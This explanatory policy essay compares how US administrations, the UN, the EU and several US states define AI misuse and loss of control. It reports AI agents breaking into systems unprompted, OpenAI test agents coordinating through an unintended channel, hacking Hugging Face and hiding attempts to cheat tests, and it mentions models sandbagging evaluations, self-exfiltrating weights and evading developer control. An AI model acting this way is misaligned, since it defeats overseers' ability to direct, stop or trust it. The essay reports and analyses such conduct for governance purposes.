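Vice-President JD Vance took this message to the Paris summit in February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". In the same speech he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He described the danger as coming from hostile states, and warned against authoritarian governments that used AI for surveillance and military purposes. At the May 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded, Senator Dick Durbin had marvelled at executives who came to "plead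 with us to regulate them". Vance suspected that large companies asking for safety rules were trying to protect themselves from competition.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four months after Britain had renamed its own institute. The center was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A permanent loss of control fits that term less well, because nobody can demonstrate it before it happens, whereas a tester can show that a model answers questions about pathogens. Lutnick also asked the center to look for weaknesses and hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. That September it reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions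 planted by an attacker. American companies took part in the center's tests voluntarily.

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump's staff published in July 2025, warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose national security risks by helping with cyberattacks and weapons development. It assigns the center to test for these risks with the developers. Its firmest measure, in the biosecurity section, would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on the institutions' word. This response to the fear of bioweapons, which resembles one Biden had ordered, places a duty on laboratories that use DNA but not on companies that build AI.

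The plan also has a passage on keeping AI under control, though few people would recognise it as being about existential risk. According to the plan, developers poorly understand how frontier systems work inside, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (finding out why a model does what it does), control and resistance to attack. Some of this research would be the same if its sponsors feared extinction instead. But someone who wants a dependable military tool has no reason to ask whether anybody should build the next, more powerful system.

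### The accord of September 2026

By mid-2026 the administration had moved partway back towards inspecting models. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because they can carry out cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. Later that summer and in the autumn, AI models broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

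On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The companies promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. In the same sentence they promise that the models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

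This puts the two dangers side by side again, as Biden's definition had. "Alignment" is a term from the debate about loss of control, and a model that hacks in ways its makers did not intend has escaped their control at least briefly. The Trump administration had shown little interest in that danger in 2025, and the break-ins are the most likely reason for the change. The signatories were responding to events that had already happened, whereas Biden's officials had worried about deception that nobody had yet seen outside a laboratory. The signatories did not mention extinction, and the word "unintended" leaves companies free to build models designed to hack, for instance to test a customer's defences.

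The accord has four layers of checks. Each company sets up its own controls, has an internal team confirm that they work, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and puts a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves. They concede in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and say they will carry them out in any case.

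*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. But the accord creates no legal requirements, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Biden's order did impose a legal requirement, though only to report information. The accord covers more, because it includes outside audits, which Biden never required.

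*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance again said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump also refused to slow development. According to the Associated Press, he said a few days before the signing that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI, while leading executives were urging caution. A promise to monitor models is consistent with this refusal only if monitoring never finds a reason to stop. The accord requires companies to fix the problems they find, but not to pause while they do so.

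### "Super intelligence" as an official term

Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition, Business Standard reported. The White House said the new name captured the technology's promise and rapid progress, according to Crowell & Moring. A year earlier, Hinton, Bengio and others had called for a ban on superintelligence. In federal documents the word now applies to a chatbot that helps people find government services, so an official who wanted to warn about superintelligence in the older sense would need a different word.

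On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its stated purpose, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. Clayton's main job is to oversee the intelligence agencies, whose expertise, as in Britain, is more useful for dealing with misuse than with loss of control.

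On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which deals only with misuse. Its founding memorandum names foreign states and their proxies, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes with AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised that "bad actors at home or abroad" would not manipulate the technology, in a statement quoted by Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

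Prosecutors naturally think in terms of misuse because they need a defendant. They can charge a fraudster under existing law. If a model broke into a website during training, they could not charge the model, and it is not clear that its developer would have committed a crime. The National Law Review reports that the task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It takes over the work of an earlier group that the department formed to challenge state AI laws, so it will both pursue criminals who use AI and oppose some state rules for the companies that make it.

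Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and Engadget expects them to investigate how the technology companies have behaved under Trump. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, about a month before Clayton's report is due.

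## How has the United Nations framed the two?

The UN Security Council, a body of 15 states responsible for international peace and security, held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023 (*9381st meeting*, 2023). Britain, which chaired the Council that month, called the meeting. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke first and warned that malicious use of AI "for terrorist, criminal or State purposes" could cause death and destruction on an unimaginable scale. His warning included states, whereas the British officials who planned the Bletchley summit concentrated on non-state actors.

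Guterres then discussed disinformation, accidents, malfunctioning systems, and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology before he mentioned the "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" that he said AI's own creators had warned about. He called these "much bigger" than the dangers he had just described, as if existential risk were the far end of a scale that starts with crime. He did not say what would cause them, so listeners could not tell whether he feared a worse terrorist attack or a machine that people could not stop.

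He did use these risks to argue that AI was the UN's business. The UN Charter speaks of protecting "succeeding generations", and Guterres said this gave the organisation a clear mandate to deal with long-term global risks. (The Charter's authors were thinking of war.)

His remedies separated the dangers more clearly than his warnings had:

- On terrorism, he asked states to agree on a global framework for overseeing the use of AI "for counter-terrorism purposes". This sounds like a measure against terrorists, but it would restrain the police and intelligence services that use AI to look for them.
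- On war, he wanted a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. He also wanted people to keep control of nuclear weapons.
- For everything else, including the existential risks, he welcomed calls for a new UN body. He suggested three existing bodies as models: the UN's climate science panel, its civil aviation agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

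The climate panel reviews research, the aviation agency sets standards, and the atomic agency inspects nuclear sites. Guterres himself gave a reason to doubt that inspections would suit AI: unlike nuclear material, AI tools can move around the world "while leaving very little trace".

### What the members wanted in 2023

Two experts spoke after Guterres. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the threats came from misuse and from the unpredictability of AI systems, and wanted governments to learn to test for both. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that both near-term and long-term AI could cause human extinction. He thought current systems had "no real understanding", but feared that they could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what death is. Unusually, he did not assume either a superintelligence or a malicious user. Zeng suggested that the Council set up a working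 group on near-term and long-term challenges.

Few of the diplomats discussed extinction. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, said AI could help both governments and non-state groups in a "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction". He also mentioned disinformation and the stability of nuclear deterrence. He announced the summit later held at Bletchley Park but did not mention loss of control, which would make up half of the summit's agenda.

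Jeffrey DeLaurentis, for the United States, listed disinformation, bias, cyber operations and human rights abuses. He wanted the Council to keep discussing when and how to act against misuse by governments or non-state actors, and said it already had experience with technologies that have both peaceful and hostile uses. Since 2004, for example, the Council has required every state to ban non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could extend that approach to terrorists who use AI, but it is much less clear how the approach would apply to a company that loses control of its own system.

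Of the four powers compared here, China came closest to giving both dangers equal weight. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said misuse by terrorists or extremists would be a significant threat to peace. He also said he did not want AI "running away from us like a wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". Zhang supported a central role for the UN and accused certain developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology.

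Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned why the Council was discussing AI. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace, and he read out its answer, which listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He then called the connection between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and claimed that the AI agreed with him, although its answer had opened with the statement that AI could pose such threats. His more serious objection was that specialised forums were already discussing weapons and cybersecurity. He opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, and said the main threat came from AI's "unscrupulous champions" in Western democracies.

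Some elected members, who serve two-year terms and have no veto, also doubted that the Council was the right place, for different reasons. Brazil's representative thought it was too early to see AI mainly as a security matter, since people had developed it mostly for civilian use. He preferred the General Assembly, where all UN members have a vote. Ghana's representative also wanted the wider membership to write the rules. He worried most about autonomous weapons but added that terrorist groups in Africa might be experimenting with AI and drones.

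Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, made the most specific proposal on existential risk. He said states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if "credible evidence" of such a risk emerged. Waiting for evidence would avoid negotiations over a danger that might not exist. But treaties take years, and good evidence might come only once the systems posing the risk were in use.

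### The counter-terrorism track

The UN's counter-terrorism officials started work on AI before the Council did. In 2021 the UN's counter-terrorism centre and its crime research institute published *Algorithms and Terrorism*, on how terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks, drone attacks, fundraising and propaganda. The report found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations were using AI directly at the time. A companion report covered how the police could use AI against terrorists online. In June 2023 Japan and the two UN bodies held an event on the misuse of AI by terrorists.

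These bodies therefore deal with both terrorists and the states that pursue them. At the UN Security Council's July 2023 meeting, the United Arab Emirates and Malta made points about counter-terrorism that had little to do with machines escaping human control. The United Arab Emirates welcomed AI that could detect terrorist activity in real time, while Malta warned that using AI for counter-terrorism raised problems of human rights, transparency and privacy.

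Loss of control largely falls outside the counter-terrorism mandate because it need not involve a terrorist. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers on its own, the hospital would need the same help as after an extremist attack, but the UN's counter-terrorism office would have no group to investigate. It would have a reason to get involved if extremists had deliberately released the agent.

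### The meetings of 2024 and 2025

The Council discussed AI again on 19 December 2024, at a meeting with 19 speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the meeting. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was one of the experts who briefed the members. He has long dismissed the idea that AI systems will take over.

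In September 2025 South Korea held the presidency and invited Guterres again, along with Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford. In the transcript, the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres says that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" while talking about the use of force. He wanted soldiers to keep control of weapons and leaders to keep control of nuclear arms, which would not stop AI companies from losing control of their models. The line still sounds like a warning about extinction, and Mishra (2025), in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, put it in the headline for the UN's own news service.

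His other priorities were regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and closing the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. He did not repeat his 2023 warning about existential risk.

Bengio raised both misuse and existential risk. He described three risks: companies or countries could use AI to gain too much power, malicious people could use it for weapons or cyberattacks, and developers could fail to align it with human intentions. At the extreme, he said, AI could "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", which would put all of humanity at risk. He wanted states to prepare for this even if the probability was small, and to agree on international "red lines". He also called for technology to verify that countries kept their agreements, because rivals would not trust each other.

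South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, illustrated both dangers without distinguishing them. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, which might grow up to eat its owner. He then compared AI to a knife, which is useful to a chef and dangerous in the hands of a robber. Keeping AI away from people who would misuse it is a sensible policy, but it does not protect against an AI that is itself dangerous.

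Other leaders had more immediate concerns. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reported that David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation in war. Somalia's president spoke of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology. The UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) proposed "resilience" as the answer, which the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report would help provide.

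### A civilian panel and dialogue

A month before that debate, the General Assembly created two bodies and limited both to non-military AI. One is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss rules. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from all regions and is the closer of the two to the climate panel that Guterres suggested as a model in 2023.

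One reason is that states were already discussing military AI elsewhere. The Assembly had adopted a resolution on it in December 2024, Guterres had then recommended a dedicated process in a report, and states were negotiating over autonomous weapons under a separate convention. Russia had complained in 2023 about duplicating such work. The exclusion probably also made governments more willing to accept the new bodies, since few would want independent scientists to examine their weapons programmes.

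Although the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves out the military, its first brief deals with security. Published on 21 September 2026, the brief is about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, was able to act on that goal, and ran in a setting that did not stop it. He says all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

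About 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They coordinated through a software tool that OpenAI had not designed for agents to communicate with each other, and they hid attempts to cheat on their tests.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This is closer to the European Union's wording than to that of the International AI Safety Report, which also requires that there be no clear way to regain control, although Bengio leads both the panel and the report. Because OpenAI regained control, the incident is an example of loss of control under the panel's definition but only a warning of it under the report's.

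The panel gave two possible explanations for the incident. The first was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The second, which it considered more serious, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control.

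The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of "collective security", meaning states protecting each other against common threats. That is the Security Council's field. The panel's present mandate excludes military AI, so if an army's AI agents escaped from a test in the same way, the panel could not study them, even though the danger might be greater.

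On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". The presidents and ministers behind it, led by Finland and Norway, wanted states to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance, and call governments together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

Guterres backed the panel. Opening the General Assembly's annual debate the next day, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI development and for an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He asked the leading AI countries to share information about safety risks, as nuclear rivals had done to avoid disaster in the cold war. According to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, he blamed "technology without accountability" rather than technology itself.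 This let him address both terrorism and runaway AI, because he could hold companies and governments responsible for failing to prevent either.

The Secretary-General did not always put loss of control first. An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc* reported that, at a Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change, he named three risks to peace: AI on the battlefield, disinformation, and an unchecked race for profit and power.

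### The meeting of 23 September 2026

Two days after the panel's brief came out, France brought Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face before the Council. It was the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The main requests below come from her article and three other reports: *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (The Indian Express), and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), written for China's state news agency.

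| Speaker | Request |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons; common testing standards; better verification; international reporting of serious incidents |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International cooperation, with governments accountable to the public shaping the most important decisions |
| Yoshua Bengio, UN panel | Licences for frontier AI |
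| Jean-Noël Barrot, France | Common rules within the UN and a global system of governance |
| Fu Cong, China | Better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
| Michael Kratsios, United States | National expertise and shared best practices, with no global regulator |

Amodei divided the dangers into misuse, such as bioterrorism, and loss of control. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, he told the Council that these were serious enough to concern it and not only economy or technology ministries. He had concentrated on misuse when he addressed the Senate in 2023, but he presented both dangers to the Council as reasons to act.

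His proposed ban would do little on its own. A 1972 treaty already prohibits its member states from developing biological weapons by any means, and terrorists are not party to treaties. The ban could help if it required governments to make AI companies block such work. Shared tests and incident reports would help against both dangers, since a tester can check whether a model gives advice on pathogens and whether it tries to escape.

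Altman also named two main failures he feared. People could lose control of the future altogether, or a person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its view of the world on everyone else. He did not include terrorism. The second failure would be deliberate harm, though those responsible might be people at the meeting. He wanted standards for capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting.

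Bengio described loss of control in terms of crime. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". This probably made the danger easier for diplomats to grasp, but it did not settle who should be held responsible for such actions. Bengio, who a year earlier had asked states to prepare for risks even if they were improbable, now called the dangers "real and imminent". He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevented them from slowing down.

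The fourth guest, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, defended open models and complained that science-fiction images and humanlike descriptions of AI needlessly frightened the public. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, nevertheless compared the state of AI to the computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the beginning of the atomic age. He argued that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control them.

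Kratsios disagreed. Shang and Tan paraphrase him as saying that rapid progress was no reason to "press pause", and he also said that nobody could govern technology they did not understand. Rishi Sunak had made much the same argument in 2023, but he had also wanted an international panel of experts. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems grow*, he said his government would watch AI closely "through the Department of Justice". The department's AI task force, announced that November, deals only with misuse.

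Russia's position had changed in one respect. In 2023 Polyanskiy had found no clear connection between AI and international security, but Russia's deputy representative now said that reducing the risks began with ensuring human control over what AI does. He still wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and he insisted that governments conduct any international dialogue by consensus.

The United States can veto any binding Council resolution, so the Council was unlikely to create an international regulator while Trump opposed one. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington the day after the Council met.

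## How do laws on advanced AI define the two kinds of harm?

Unlike the Security Council, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have made rules that bind AI companies. All four require developers of the most advanced models to assess certain dangers and report certain incidents, and their rules cover both misuse and loss of control.

In the opening findings of SB 53, which became law in September 2025, California's legislators justified the law by citing their concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

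### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online copy of the Act, has three elements:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
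- It must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and customers that build on a model.

The definition doesn't mention intent or set a minimum number of deaths, so it could cover an engineered pandemic, a model that nobody can shut down, or a model that distorts elections.

*Recital 110*, an explanatory note in the EU AI Act, covers both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". It lists weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. The largest harm it describes is a chain reaction that damages a whole city, community or field of activity, which is far short of extinction.

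Like Biden's executive order, the Act uses computing power to identify the models it covers. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The independent experts who drafted the EU's guidance, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, had assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the guidance from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

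*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires companies above the threshold to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

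Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks:

- **CBRN:** a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
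- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Three of these risks are mainly about misuse, although the CBRN category includes accidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, and it sets out the same procedure for every risk they find. They write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and start again. They must complete this process before putting a model on the market, but they choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

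The technical rules also cover both dangers. Testers have to be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse it. They also have to guard against a model deliberately doing badly on the test. In the section on theft, "insider threats" include disgruntled employees and AI models. The term "(self-)exfiltration" covers both a thief copying a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) and the model copying them itself.

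### Catastrophic risk in California

California's definition has numbers. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A single incident has to cause the harm. The model must also do at least one of these things:

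- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons rule deals with misuse, and the evasion rule deals with loss of control. The rule on unsupervised acts could cover either, since a criminal might release an AI agent on purpose or an agent might attack without being told to. That rule is narrower than the similar part of Biden's order, which covered models that enabled powerful cyberattacks whether or not a person was directing them.

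Fifty casualties is a low threshold for a catastrophe. The House of Lords committee used a scale that defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, and Chin's examples began at several million. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the final threshold as more than 50 deaths, but serious injuries also count, so an incident could meet it without killing anyone.

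The legislators excluded three kinds of risk. The first comes from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, so the law counts only what researchers call uplift, the extra help a model gives compared with other sources. Those sources can't be other foundation models, so a company could cite a textbook in its defence but not a rival's chatbot.

SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If an American intelligence agency used a model in a lawful cyber operation, the danger to people nearby would not count as catastrophic risk, no matter how many people were in danger. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments, California's own agencies or federal officials who break the law. Under a separate clause, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

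The last exclusion covers harm caused by a model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies were in this second group. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The plan must cover the possibility that a model will evade the company's own oversight, which could happen before any customer has a chance to misuse it.

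California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The law does not let officials stop a release because they think a model is too dangerous.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislators described a similar pair of worries in the original RAISE Act of 2025. They wrote that AI companies and scientists were preparing for AI that could help with cyberattacks and bioweapons and "even circumvent controls imposed by developers" (quoted in the New York Law Journal, 2025). The governor negotiated changes to the bill, signed it that December, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

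The amendments brought the law closer to California's, according to the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York dropped a requirement for outside audits but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A new office, paid for by developers, will enforce the law and write further rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

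Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Lawyers at Akerman compare this approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose information without deciding which of them are good investments. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass.

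| Law | Misuse covered | Loss of control covered | Threshold | State or military use | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation | Yes | No casualty figure; generally models above 10²⁵ operations | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents in 2 to 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Help with CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and some other crimes | Yes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage; models above 10²⁶ operations | Excludes lawful federal activity | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents in 15 days |
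| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | Definition close to California's | Similar to California's, with incident reports in 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | Definition close to California's | Similar to California's, with annual audits from 2028 |

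Illinois also allows higher penalties than California, up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Congress has not passed a comparable law, though Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed an AI Risk Evaluation Act.

### An attack on a water system

Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model to plan and carry out an attack on a town's water system. The pumps stop and a hospital loses its supply. Sixty people are seriously injured, but nobody dies. The model's developer is subject to SB 53 and has signed the EU Code.

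The 60 serious injuries pass California's threshold. But the model must also have done one of the three things in the definition, and none clearly fits. The model did not help make or release a chemical weapon, unless perhaps the attackers poisoned the water with chemicals from the treatment plant. It did what its users wanted, so it did not escape their control. It took part in a cyberattack, but the criminals supervised it.

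The developer therefore probably has no duty to report the attack under SB 53, even though legislators gave AI-enabled hacking as one of their reasons for passing the law. It might have a duty if the criminals had given the model one instruction and left it to work unattended, because the attack might then have had "no meaningful human oversight". It would certainly have one if they had stolen the model's weights to carry out the attack, because a developer has to report a theft of weights that leads to even one injury.

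Under the EU Code, the same attack is plainly reportable. Cyber offence is one of the four risks, so the developer should already have considered how a malicious user might attack infrastructure. After the attack, its deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
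- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If engineers can restart the pumps the next morning, the disruption may not count as irreversible, and the developer would have five days to send an initial report. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and explain how the attackers got round its safeguards.

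The developer has to report an incident even if its model contributed only indirectly, but it is uncertain how indirect the contribution can be. In draft guidance on incidents, the European Commission (2025) treated a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, but it wrote that guidance for AI systems other than general-purpose models.

In a second version of this case, no one tells the model to attack. A company asks an AI agent built on the model to look for weaknesses in the company's own network, but the agent attacks the water system instead. The pumps still stop and the same 60 people are hurt.

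In California the developer now has to report the incident. The agent carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and probably also evaded its user's control. The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen this, and that it was therefore not a catastrophic risk as the law defines one. But it would still have to report a "loss of control" that caused bodily injury to even one person. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so a developer that wanted to avoid reporting would probably argue about what the term means.

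The developer has 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it finds that people are still in imminent danger, perhaps because a hospital has no water, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's 72-hour deadline would apply to a similar incident there from January 2027.

The European deadlines stay the same, because they depend on what happened to the pumps and the people. The developer's analysis would change more than its paperwork. The developer would have to examine the attack as a possible loss of control and explain why the model went beyond its instructions. It would need to retrain the model or limit what agents built on it can do, rather than check its customers more closely.

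### What the thresholds count and miss

California's threshold allows people who disagree about AI to support the same law, because it counts 51 people hurt the same way whether the cause is a terrorist's nerve gas or an escaped AI system. A legislator who worries about terrorists and thinks rogue AI is science fiction can vote for the law, and so can one who holds the opposite view.

The reporting rules treat the two kinds of harm less evenly. If terrorists use a model through an ordinary account, the developer has to report the attack only if it meets the full definition of a catastrophe, but a loss of control is reportable after one injury. If a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, that may be reportable before anyone is hurt, provided the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured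 nobody when they broke into Hugging Face and hid their attempts to cheat, so under SB 53 that incident would probably be reportable only as this kind of deception. Under the EU Code, it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which has to be reported within five days.

SB 53 has no higher category for extinction. The maximum fine for each violation is the same whether a developer ignored a risk to 60 people or to everybody. No fine could be collected after an extinction, so only the duties that apply before a disaster could help, such as assessing the risk and acting on the results. Companies may set several levels of danger in their own plans, including a separate one for extinction, but they don't have to.

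The EU Code comes closest to describing existential risk in its list of features that can make a risk systemic. One is damage that would be "difficult or impossible to reverse". This could describe human extinction, but also the permanent loss of another species or of public trust.

Counting casualties would also miss a small group that used AI to seize power permanently without hurting anyone. SB 53 would cover the risk only if the group's methods could also cause harm above the threshold. The EU Code covers it better because it includes "concentration of power" among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for risks beyond the four it specifies.

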